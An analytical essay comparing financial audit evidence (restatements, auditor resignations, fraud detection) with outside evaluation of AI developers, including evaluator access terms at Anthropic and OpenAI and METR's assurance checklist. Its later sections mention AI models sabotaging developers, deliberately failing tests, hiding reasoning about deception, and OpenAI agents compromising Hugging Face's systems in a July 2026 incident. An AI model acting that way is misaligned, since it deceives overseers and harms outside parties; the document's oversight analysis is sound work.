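Restatements often come before resignations, so a study that merely counts companies with both will greatly overstate how well a resignation predicts a restatement. In *Evidence on the association between financial restatements and auditor resignations* (2012), Huang and Scholz estimated that a restatement "dramatically" raises the odds that the auditor will resign. Errors in last year's figures give the auditor good reason to doubt this year's. The effect seems to come mainly from the worst restatements, such as those that involve fraud or turn a profit into a loss.

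Companies also react to restatements by dismissing their auditors. *Do Financial Restatements Lead to Auditor Changes?* reports that companies are more likely to change auditors after announcing a restatement. Investors can welcome the change. According to *Determinants and Market Consequences of Auditor Dismissals after Accounting Restatements*, when the company hired a new auditor of similar size, the market's reaction to the dismissal was 5.9% after a severe restatement and 0.6% after a milder one.

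In 17.3% of the auditor changes in Cho and colleagues' sample, the company had announced a restatement in the year before it appointed the new auditor. In only 7.1% did it later restate the last accounts that the departing auditor had signed. The two figures cover different accounting years, so they are not strictly comparable, but counting restatements without checking their dates would make auditor changes seem to predict restatements much better than they do.

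### Eight companies in a hundred

An auditor's departure can predict only the restatements that follow it. PCAOB's *Data Points* (2025) covers all changes of auditor from 2005 to 2024 and counts only "Big R" restatements, in which the company formally announces that investors can no longer rely on its earlier accounts. About 3% of companies made such an announcement each year. Of these, 29% had changed auditors in the previous year, compared with 11% of companies in general.

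Those percentages show how many restating companies changed auditors, but an investor needs to know how many companies that change auditors restate. Out of 1,000 companies, 110 change auditors in a year and 30 announce a restatement. About nine of the 30 (29%) are among the 110 that changed auditors, so about 8% of companies that change auditors restate. The other 21 are among the 890 that did not change, a rate of just over 2%.

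PCAOB does not separate resignations from dismissals, but Cho and colleagues' figures allow a rough comparison. They grouped together five warnings about the client: a resignation, an accounting disagreement, unreliable management, an illegal act and an SEC inquiry. About 95% of the companies in this group had lost their auditor through a resignation. The correlation between belonging to the group and restating later was only 0.02. For two yes-or-no variables, a correlation can be turned into a difference between rates:

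difference = correlation × (standard deviation of restating ÷ standard deviation of belonging to the group) = 0.02 × (0.256 ÷ 0.417) ≈ 1.2 percentage points

Since 7.1% of all the companies restated, the rates work out at about 8% for the group and 7% for the rest.

| Companies | Later restatements per 100 | Figures from |
|---|---|---|
| No recent change of auditor | about 2 | PCAOB |
| Any change of auditor in the past year | about 8 | PCAOB |
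| Change of auditor with a warning about the client, nearly always a resignation | about 8 | Cho and colleagues |
| Change of auditor without such a warning | about 7 | Cho and colleagues |

The top and bottom halves of the table measure slightly different things. PCAOB counts serious ("Big R") restatements announced within a year of the change, while Cho and colleagues count later restatements of one particular year's accounts. Big R restatements are a minority. Audit Analytics (2020) found that 79.7% of the restatements disclosed in 2019 were revisions, which a company includes in a regular report without first warning that the old figures are unreliable.

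Neither comparison pairs each company that lost its auditor with a similar one that did not, so part of the gap between two and eight must reflect the kind of company that changes auditors. Cho and colleagues did adjust for size, losses and other differences when they compared one departure with another, and they found no significant link between warnings about the client and later restatements. Their estimate implies that the odds of restatement are about 14% higher after such a warning, but the 95% range runs from about 13% lower to 49% higher. There could easily be a modest effect, though probably not a large one.

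The hypothetical refusal in Section 3 was six times as common among companies with misstated accounts as among sound ones. By the PCAOB's figures, a change of auditor is a little under three times as common among companies that restate as among those that do not. Such a change deserves some attention, but 92 of 100 companies that make one will not announce a serious restatement in the following year.

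Restatement may be too narrow a test of whether the auditor was right to resign. Ghosh and Tang followed companies for three years after a resignation and found that they were more likely to face class-action lawsuits, have internal control problems and lose their stock exchange listing. Some companies, such as Longtop, collapse before they can restate. Catanach et al. (2011), in *An Ex Post Examination of Auditor Resignations*, found that companies that ended up with a smaller audit firm had weaker finances, survived for less time and had more bad outcomes than those a large firm accepted. The large firms were choosier, so a large successor firm is a mildly reassuring sign.

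### Reasons that explain little, and dates that explain more

American companies must disclose serious disagreements with a departing auditor, but these disclosures do little to separate worrying departures from routine ones. Burks and Stevens (2021) studied dismissals and found that the bad news companies disclosed did not help to predict restatements. Roddel (2021), in *Disclosures on auditor firings are useless in forecasting restatement trouble, study shows*, reports that the sample contained about 1,400 dismissals. Burks thinks companies disclose disagreements so rarely and inconsistently that the disclosures have lost their value.

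The date of the dismissal was more useful. Companies normally settle on an auditor early in the financial year, so one that dismisses its auditor in the second half has changed its mind within months. A future restatement was roughly 40% more likely after these late dismissals, yet the companies were no more likely than others to disclose a dispute. According to the magazine CFO, Burks and Stevens found a similar risk after late dismissals and resignations. That would help explain why Cho and colleagues found so little difference between resignations and other departures, which include late dismissals.

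*Determinants and consequences of auditor switching during fiscal year‐end audit fieldwork* (Kim, Mande and Son, 2023) examines companies that changed auditors after the fiscal year had ended but before the audit report was out. These changes made up about 10% of all auditor changes between 2003 and 2017. They were more likely than other changes to be followed by a restatement in the new auditor's first year, and the share price fell further. But the companies disclosed fewer problems than those that changed auditors in the fourth quarter, which in turn disclosed fewer than those that changed earlier.

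Even the words "resigned" and "dismissed" are unreliable. A company that expects its auditor to resign can dismiss it first. An auditor may also agree to leave quietly and give the client time to find a successor. Letters from departing auditors in Britain have been unreliable too. The 2018 working paper on disclosures cites research by Dunn and others (1999), who found that very few of these auditors mentioned problems that shareholders and creditors should know about.

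In 2010 the SEC asked Blue Wave Group why it had fired its auditor, and the company replied that its main contact at the firm was "an associate still in school, not a seasoned professional". Roddel gives this as an example of how much more a direct question can reveal than the standard form.

### Successors who look again

A new auditor may reveal old errors simply by checking more carefully. All new auditors must test the opening balances, but some re-audit the whole previous year, including profit and cash flow. Cho and colleagues found re-audits in 748 of 5,299 auditor changes, or 14%. Companies restated the old accounts after 13.8% of changes with a re-audit and 6.0% of those without one.

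If the accounts that nobody re-audited had been as bad as those that were re-audited, re-auditing them would have led to about 630 restatements instead of the 270 or so that occurred. The figure of 630 is probably too high, because successor auditors choose which accounts to re-audit. They were much more likely to re-audit if the previous auditor had lost its registration or been barred by the SEC. They were also more likely to if the previous auditor had called management unreliable, and re-audited about ten of the roughly 19 such companies. A resignation alone made no significant difference to whether they re-audited, so successors apparently treat it as a fairly weak warning too.

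Successor auditors also have a commercial motive to re-audit. They did so more often when they could expect to win clients from the firm they had replaced, and they later won more of those clients. The Big Four re-audited less than 3% of their new clients. Restatements therefore depend partly on how inaccurate the old accounts were and partly on whether anyone had a reason to check them.

A re-audit has the same weakness as the wholesaler's February count, because the new auditor has to reconstruct last year's stock from the company's records of purchases and sales.

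### Qualified opinions, disclaimers and the search for a softer auditor

Research that follows companies from a qualified opinion or a disclaimer to a later restatement is hard to find. American data help little because SEC staff reject accounts with an opinion qualified for scope. Chinese listed companies can publish modified opinions, but few receive them. About 2% of the opinions for 2014 to 2018 were non-standard in the sample of 1,429 Chinese companies used in *Impact of managerial overconfidence on abnormal audit fee*. *Gradual Acquisition of Professional Knowledge, Audit Quality and Audit Fees* reports restatements in 4.3% of 32,389 yearly observations.

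These two samples cover different companies, but together they set rough limits on how often restatements follow modified opinions. Out of 1,000 annual reports, about 20 would have a modified opinion and 43 would need restating. If the opinions had no predictive value, about one of the 20 would be restated. If they were perfect predictors, all 20 would be, and 23 of the 43 restatements would still come from companies with clean opinions. Base rates alone cannot show where the actual number lies between one and 20.

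Restatement is also an awkward test of whether the auditor was right. If an auditor qualifies an opinion because a figure is wrong, readers learn of the error when the opinion is published, even if the company never reissues the accounts. If the auditor disclaims an opinion, there may be no reliable figures to restate. Modified opinions do make delisting more likely, according to *How Does a Company’s ESG Performance Affect the Issuance of an Audit*, but that does not prove the auditors right, because a stock exchange may be reacting to the opinion itself, as Tokyo's did with Nidec.

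Companies may also avoid a modified opinion by changing auditors, a practice known as opinion shopping. Cho and colleagues' review of earlier research reports that companies tend to change auditors after a qualified opinion, a going-concern warning or an adverse opinion on their internal controls. Colorado State University's *Companies that miss earnings expectations are more likely to fire their auditors* (2023) describes Lohwasser's finding that companies whose profits fell just short of analysts' forecasts were more likely to dismiss their auditor. Some may have done so because the auditor had refused to let them stretch the figures.

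It is less clear that shopping works. A company can leave a strict auditor and find that the next one is no softer. To detect successful shopping, a researcher has to estimate the opinion the company would have received if it had stayed, which nobody can observe. The 2018 working paper cites a study of small British companies that found some support for the idea, and research by Davidson and others (2006), who found that profit manipulation does not increase on average after a change of auditor. Cho and colleagues found no sign that companies used re-audits to remove a going-concern warning.

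If opinion shopping works, it makes both resignations and modified opinions weaker signals of a later restatement. The company most likely to receive a qualified opinion would instead get a clean one from a new auditor, and the only public sign would be a dismissal with a bland explanation.

### How much weight each signal can bear

The most useful signal is probably a departing auditor who gives specific facts or says that management cannot be trusted, although such cases are too rare to calculate a reliable restatement rate. The next most useful is a late departure. If seven in every 100 companies that change auditors later restate, the 40% increase associated with a late departure would raise that to about ten. A resignation with no successor named also deserves attention, but the evidence for it comes from share prices and signs of manipulation in the accounts, not from restatements.

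An unexplained resignation with a successor in place should raise an outsider's suspicion of a misstatement only slightly more than any other change of auditor. By contrast, a qualified opinion or a disclaimer is useful mainly because the auditor states in it which figures are wrong or unsupported, information that a count of restatements cannot provide.

### Errors that nobody finds

Auditors seldom expose fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, reading about 800 news articles per case to identify who first exposed each one. Auditors accounted for 10% of the cases, compared with 17% for employees, 13% each for the media and industry regulators, and 7% for the SEC.

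The auditors' share rose from 6% to 24% after the reforms that followed the Enron and WorldCom scandals, so rules and liability can evidently change how auditors behave. These percentages somewhat understate the auditors' role, because they leave out frauds that auditors prevented by making a company correct a false figure before publication. But auditors who spoke up were more likely to lose the client than those who didn't, and there was no significant evidence that they won new clients in return.

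Dyck, Morse and Zingales later estimated how many corporate frauds go undetected in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (2023). When the audit firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its former clients had to find new auditors and came under much closer scrutiny, which made existing frauds more likely to surface. By comparing how often frauds came to light with and without this scrutiny, the economists concluded that only about one-third are detected in normal times. They estimate that 10% of large listed companies are committing securities fraud in an average year.

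If ten companies in every 100 are committing fraud and about three of them will be caught, about seven of the 97 with clean records are also committing fraud. Knowing that a company has not been caught therefore lowers the probability of fraud only from 10% to about 7%. These figures do not apply exactly to restatements, because securities fraud includes more than false accounts. Restatements also correct honest mistakes, which too can stay in the accounts for years if nobody has a reason to look.

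## Laws and contracts that decide what an AI auditor may see and publish

Outside auditors can look for hidden errors only where a law or contract gives them access. Company law in many countries gives financial auditors a right to see the books. An evaluator checking an AI developer's safety claims usually has only the access the developer has agreed to. The European Union's yearly audits of large online platforms are closer to financial audits, and their rules cover what happens when an auditor can't get the evidence.

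### Compulsory audits of online platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA) puts extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37 requires each of them to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the DSA, such as handling complaints about deleted posts and assessing the risks its service creates for children. The auditor also checks whether the company has kept promises it made under voluntary codes of conduct.

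Under Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act, the platform must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises and answer oral and written questions. It may not hamper the audit or unduly influence it. Fines for breaking the Act can reach 6% of a company's worldwide yearly turnover, so a platform risks far more by withholding evidence than a British finance director who faces a £1,000 fine. But the platform chooses its own auditor. To limit the resulting conflict of interest, Article 37 bans fees that depend on the audit's result and excludes firms that have sold the platform related services in the previous 12 months.

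Delegated Regulation 2024/436, the European Commission's detailed rules for these audits, borrows heavily from financial auditing. It requires the auditor to obtain reasonable assurance and to analyse inherent, control and detection risk. The auditor gives a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" for each duty. A negative conclusion resembles an adverse opinion, because it means the auditor is reasonably sure that the platform broke the rule.

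Article 37 requires the report to explain the circumstances and reasons if the auditor cannot examine something or reach an opinion. For example, if a video platform will not hand over the logs of its recommendation system, the auditor can write that they could not assess the system's risks to children, explain why, and still report that the platform handles complaints properly. ISA 705 bars financial auditors from combining a disclaimer with favourable opinions in this way, but the combination suits an audit of separate duties, and most AI safety claims resemble a list of such duties.

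The platforms published their first audit reports in late 2024, and several had received negative opinions. A single negative conclusion on a legal duty makes the overall opinion on those duties negative, so a platform can fail overall while meeting nearly all of them. If a platform has 60 duties and a 98% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, its chance of meeting all of them is only about 30% (0.98^60). Readers therefore learn very little from a count of negative opinions, and more from the conclusions on particular duties.

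Some auditors in that first round gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating. Management had not necessarily refused them anything, and an auditor may have sensible reasons not to prejudge a regulator's decision. But readers got no outside view on some of the most contested questions.

The DSA also has a workable rule on redaction. A platform may remove confidential information from the public report, along with details that would create security weaknesses or harm users. It must then send the complete report to the Commission and its national regulator, with its reasons for each removal. Officials with legal powers can therefore read the missing passages and judge whether those reasons were genuine.

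### Facebook's privacy assessments

A legal duty to be reviewed doesn't guarantee a thorough review, as Facebook's case in the United States shows. In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, settled charges that Facebook had misled users about privacy. The settlement required an outside professional to assess the company's privacy programme every two years for the next 20 years, and Facebook hired PwC as the assessor.

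PwC examined Facebook management's assertion that the programme was effective. Facebook listed its own controls, and PwC tested them. This is a normal way to arrange an assurance engagement, but an assessor who works from management's list may never test a risk that management left off it.

In its report for February 2015 to February 2017, PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working well enough to give reasonable assurance. During that period, in December 2015, Facebook had learned from press reports that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained users' data through a quiz app. When the affair became a worldwide scandal in 2018, the public version of PwC's assessment was heavily redacted.

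The FTC changed the terms in 2019, when Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty. Under the new order, the assessor must gather facts, take samples and run tests independently, and may not rely primarily on management's assertions. Facebook may not mislead the assessor, whom the FTC can approve or remove. Each of these terms specifies something the 2012 order had left largely to Facebook and its assessor, which suggests that a law or order on AI audits should specify what kind of evidence is required as well as how often reviews take place.

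### What European law gives AI evaluators

The EU's AI Act gives strong access powers to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable general-purpose models. The Office can demand documents from a developer and, if those are not enough, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. A developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Private evaluators have no general right under the Act to enter a developer's offices. Developers must test these models and reduce serious risks, but they may do the testing themselves.

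How much the AI Office could see was still under discussion in the spring of 2026. The Act mentions access through programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI rules, welcomed a draft regulation that specified what this included: the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), the infrastructure it runs on, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. This is considerably more than an evaluator gets by only sending questions to a finished model, which is a little like auditing a company by interviewing the finance director without being allowed to open the ledger.

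The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, goes further on outside evaluation. Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models. The main exceptions are when the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, and when the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception is understandable because the field has so few evaluators, but it lets the developer decide who counts as qualified. The Code calls for evaluators to have appropriate access but does not define this in detail.

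### The United States relies on promises

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments. It does not require an outside audit. An earlier Californian bill would have, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. In December 2025, New York's governor signed a law broadly similar to SB 53.

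SB 53 lets developers redact information to protect trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing what the redaction protects, and must keep the unredacted text for five years. Nobody outside the company automatically reads that text, but it should still exist if someone investigates later.

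The federal government has asked AI developers to cooperate but has not required them to. An executive order signed in June 2026 did not compel AI companies to share information about their latest models, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). In August the White House reviewed a framework for vetting models with several developers. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that it had no plans to publish the details. Without those details, outsiders could not judge how demanding the tests were or what passing them showed.

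On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Each company promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on its safety practices.

According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the company first sets up technical controls, and an internal team checks that they work. The outside auditor then assesses the controls too and reports to an independent committee of the board. This structure is sensible because an evaluator obstructed by engineers could complain to that committee, much as a company auditor can take a blocked bank confirmation to the audit committee.

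But the accord is voluntary, and it names neither a common auditor nor a method of testing. Reuters notes that Trump has called the one-page document "morally binding". A developer could comply by hiring an evaluator to examine one narrow control for two weeks. Their contract would then determine whether the public learned anything. The companies were already negotiating such contracts when they signed the accord.

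### The dispute over who controls publication

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". But in October, two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and that as late as 5 October they still wanted strict editorial control. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

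The companies were worried about "embedded" evaluators, who work inside the developer's offices and might carry its secrets to a rival. One source said the two sides had discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. Such a ban could make it harder for outsiders to compare developers, because so few groups can do this work.

Anthropic replied that the description was not accurate for all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports, that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

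The sources were anonymous, so an outsider can't check their account of the talks. But the replies confirm a good part of it, since Anthropic acknowledged a right to approve newcomers' reports. Reuters also saw an existing contract under which an evaluator may not publish confidential information without the developer's consent. Such clauses are common in technology contracts, but they can work much like a veto if the developer decides what counts as confidential.

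For three weeks in July and August 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates dangerous AI capabilities, and Redwood Research, which studies how people might lose control of AI, tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so, so readers could not tell whether anything had been removed. Both groups said they expected more transparency in future.

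In an open letter in September, evaluators set out their minimum conditions: independent control of findings, broad access to the developers and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed the letter, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

Soon after the request for protection, in October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, and two of them believe it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes their account and says they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. Outsiders cannot settle that disagreement, but one of the three, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, frightened employees are less useful to an evaluator.

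### Anthropic's three levels of access

According to Reuters, on 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced a system with three levels of access for evaluators. Those on the first level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. One of them is SecureBio, a nonprofit that was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators on the second level receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic may redact their reports, but they may publicly challenge the redactions. Evaluators on the third level also get access like an employee's, and their publication rights are similar to those on the second.

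Only METR had reached the third level. Six of its staff received company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic's employees may share information with the METR staff as they would with a colleague working on the same risks. The arrangement excludes customer data, legally privileged material and details of the models' architecture.

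Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it doesn't reveal the redacted text. Defining the categories in advance is an improvement because a developer that has just read an embarrassing draft is a poor judge of what should be secret.

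METR had published its own proposal the day before. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic's terms clearly meet much of the request for openness. Timing deserves more attention than it has received, because a developer releases new models every few months. An evaluator who is free to publish but has to wait half a year for a redaction decision may describe a model that is no longer in use.

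The first level is harder to defend as independent assurance because a right of approval lets the developer suppress a correct finding, and readers who see only the approved reports cannot know how many others there were. Anthropic argues that new evaluators need time to learn how its models work, and a newcomer may well publish something wrong or dangerous by mistake. But a right to comment on a draft would catch most mistakes. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio broader rights after its review.

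### OpenAI's agreements of November

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's public terms are the most detailed. Six Apollo researchers will spend four months at OpenAI examining whether models could secretly work against their developers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that they will assess four claims, including that training did not encourage such behaviour and that models have not attempted it in internal use.

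OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. The same limit applies to redactions, which can cover even the evidence behind Apollo's conclusions. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects those conclusions and how readers can interpret them. It will also list the questions it could not assess, as the DSA requires platform auditors to do.

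The rule for conversations with employees is stricter, because Apollo cannot publish what it learns from them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. There is a case for the rule, since an employee may be mistaken. In a company audit, by contrast, the auditor decides how much weight to give an employee's remark, and management's refusal to confirm a fact counts against management.

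OpenAI also selects which employees Apollo may speak to. Assessors approached by anyone else must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In the same article, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

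The other three engagements are narrower or less public. METR can set its own priorities, but only within OpenAI's largest training run of a particular type. OpenAI acknowledges this is less than METR proposed. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire's work is meant mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so by ICAEW's definition much of it is closer to consultancy than assurance.

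In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Critics say the agreements fall well short of this and, judging by the published terms, they are right. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that no assessment is truly independent if OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate.

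That seems too strong. Apollo could reach a sound conclusion about one model over one period if OpenAI gave it all the relevant evidence and the published claim were just as narrow, much as an accountant can give an opinion on a balance sheet alone. If OpenAI withheld relevant records to protect its intellectual property, that would be a scope limitation. The overall plan also has a gap because, as thezvi notes, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

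The main arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | What the outsider may see | Who controls the public report |
|---|---|---|
| Platform audit under the DSA | All relevant data and premises, by law | The platform may redact; regulators receive the full text and the reasons |
| Anthropic, first level | Evidence for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve it |
| Anthropic, second level | More information than the first | The evaluator, subject to redactions it may challenge publicly |
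| METR at Anthropic, third level | Roughly what internal risk assessors see, with three exclusions | METR, subject to defined redactions it may challenge publicly |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer 2026 | Internal code, documents and some staff | A summary only; OpenAI could redact it, and the evaluators could not independently say so |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Evidence on four claims, and staff OpenAI selects | Apollo, subject to redactions whose effect it may explain |

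### Why some secrecy is reasonable

Financial auditors also keep their clients' information confidential. Shareholders read an opinion of a few pages and never see the working papers, which may contain customers' names, wages and contract terms. The DSA likewise binds platform auditors to professional secrecy. An audit can therefore be useful even if the auditor keeps some information confidential. Confidentiality can also improve the audit, because a developer will show more to an evaluator who can keep the information private.

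AI developers have another reason for caution, because some findings could help people do harm. If an evaluator finds a sequence of prompts that makes a model explain how to culture a dangerous virus, publishing it would be reckless. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* asks evaluators to state clearly what they measured, how they did it and why the method suits the purpose. According to the UK AI Security Institute's summary, it makes an exception for sensitive material, such as datasets on weapons or cyberattacks and ways to get round a model's safeguards. Publishing test questions can also spoil the test, because a later model may be trained on them.

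Customer data is the simplest case, because people who type their medical history into a chatbot have not agreed to let an outside evaluator read it. But withholding these conversations could hide the best evidence of a model's misconduct. Developers might solve this by removing names or letting the evaluator run approved searches.

Trade secrets are harder to handle. Developers spend heavily on training methods that a competitor could copy from a one-paragraph description, and sharing them with an evaluator creates another place from which they could be stolen. METR disclosed in August 2026 that it had suffered two security incidents that year. Attackers stole a key for using public models in one and probed its public systems in the other. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but the incidents show that developers' fear of theft is not just an excuse.

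Yet the commercially valuable facts are often the ones a reader needs. Reuters reports that this overlap has already led to disputes and redactions. Suppose a developer claims that its latest model does not greatly speed up the company's research. The best evidence might be a chart of how quickly the company has been improving its training methods. Rivals would want that chart too, so the developer can sincerely call it a trade secret even though it is the main support for the safety claim.

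### Whether a right to object is enough

Giving evaluators the right to say publicly that a redaction is unjustified removes the worst problem with the summer pilot at OpenAI, where readers could not tell whether the published summary was complete. The right should also discourage frivolous redactions, because a developer would not want the press to report that its own evaluator thinks it is hiding something.

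How much readers can infer from an evaluator's silence depends on how freely the evaluator objects to redactions. Suppose developers redact 100 passages, 20 of them without justification. An evaluator that doesn't fear the consequences of objecting challenges 14 of those 20 and mistakenly challenges 4 of the 80 justified redactions. Of the 82 redactions left unchallenged, 6, or about 7%, are unjustified. Readers can therefore reasonably be reassured when such an evaluator raises no objection.

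Now suppose a second evaluator has the same right on paper but worries about losing access, and so objects to only 4 of the 20 unjustified redactions and, as before, 4 of the other 80. Of the 92 unchallenged redactions, 16 are unjustified, or about 17%, which is barely better than the 20% the reader started with.

The worry about access is realistic. OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from METR and Redwood's report on a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The two groups said that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing. But according to Reuters, they also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced their judgement in drafting, editing and redacting the report. Few evaluators are better placed than METR to resist that pressure, since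 it had announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. It could survive losing a contract, but it would still need developers to give it access to their internal records.

Even if an auditor objects to a redaction without fear, the objection has limited force because nobody is appointed to settle the dispute. If METR says a redaction was unjustified and Anthropic disagrees, readers can't judge who is right because they can't see the passage. Under the DSA, a regulator could read it. Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which officials work permanently inside the largest banks. But a bank cannot choose its supervisor, and the supervisor can order the bank to change. A developer could come closer to that model by agreeing in advance to let a retired judge or a government institute with security clearance read disputed passages and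 publish a ruling.

Redacting evidence also does less damage than redacting a conclusion. If METR may write that it has seen strong evidence against a safety claim, readers learn the essential point even without the chart, just as shareholders learn from a qualified opinion without seeing the ledger. Because readers have to trust METR's judgement, a contract should protect the wording of conclusions more firmly than the supporting detail. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR tries to mark where its conclusions rest on nonpublic evidence, so readers at least know which ones they must take on trust. For an earlier review, METR had read five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version of its report.

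The right to object covers only what the evaluator has seen. METR can complain if Anthropic deletes a paragraph from its report, but it may not examine the details of the models' architecture, so it cannot say whether they would have changed a conclusion. Apollo can ask to interview another OpenAI employee without knowing which one it should ask for. An evaluator can state what it did not see and explain which claims depend on it, but the developer's word is still the main evidence for those claims.

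## What outside reviews of AI developers could and could not verify

METR wrote most of the detailed outside reviews of AI developers published so far, but it did not want its early work called an audit. It described its tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude as informal pilots or research collaborations. A nondisclosure agreement covered the work, so METR had neither a right nor a duty to tell outsiders what it found. Nobody formally expected its findings to affect whether the developers released the models.

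METR also lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation. In its system card for GPT-4, the document that describes the model's tests and risks, OpenAI acknowledged that METR could not train the model further and never had the final version. That version could handle longer texts and was sometimes better at solving problems. METR was right not to call its tests an audit, because readers who took them for one would have trusted them far too much.

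### The assurance checklist

An outside evaluator can test a model but usually cannot watch the developer train it. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it therefore asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions, which METR called an assurance checklist. The checklist serves much the same purpose as the representation letter that management signs for a financial auditor.

Readers of the GPT-5 evaluation could not see exactly what OpenAI had confirmed. Sato, a METR staff member, said the published version left out the checklist's specific wording, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. Sato added that none of this had affected METR's conclusions.

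Two months later METR printed the full text of a similar checklist, though without the answers, in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It contains ten assumptions, and these six show what they are for:

| What the developer confirms | What could go wrong if it is false |
|---|---|
| It did not train the model in a way that would quietly reduce a dangerous capability | The model could be more dangerous than its test results suggest |
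| The model has no surprising features that METR does not know about, such as notes shared between many copies | METR would be testing a weaker system than the one the developer's staff use |
| The model does not do unusually large amounts of computation between one visible word and the next | The model could plan something without leaving readable reasoning |
| Training did not penalise the model for writing down reasoning about deception or cheating | The model may have learned to leave such reasoning out |
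| Nobody saw the model fail tests on purpose, although monitoring should have caught it | The test scores could be too low |
| METR has all the other information that researchers would consider essential | Any of METR's conclusions could be wrong |

The last assumption is much like management's confirmation that it has given the auditor everything, and it is just as hard to check. Several of the others concern only what the developer knows. But while financial auditors have a standard for what they must do if an item is left blank, AI evaluators have none.

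METR improved on the representation letter in one way, by asking Anthropic to let Anthropic employees read the company's answers so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. In a financial audit, the finance director's letter normally goes to the auditor without other staff, such as warehouse workers, seeing it.

### A first answer that was wrong

METR used the second checklist to review *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). Sabotage risk is the risk that an AI system will act on its own, against its developer's intentions, in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It described the exercise as practice for possible future obligations under its safety policy, and published the report with both METR's review and an internal one.

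METR received unredacted drafts, the internal review, sample data from earlier tests and Anthropic's answers to the checklist. In one answer, Anthropic indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it replies. When METR asked for more detail, Anthropic looked again and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. It then revised parts of its report.

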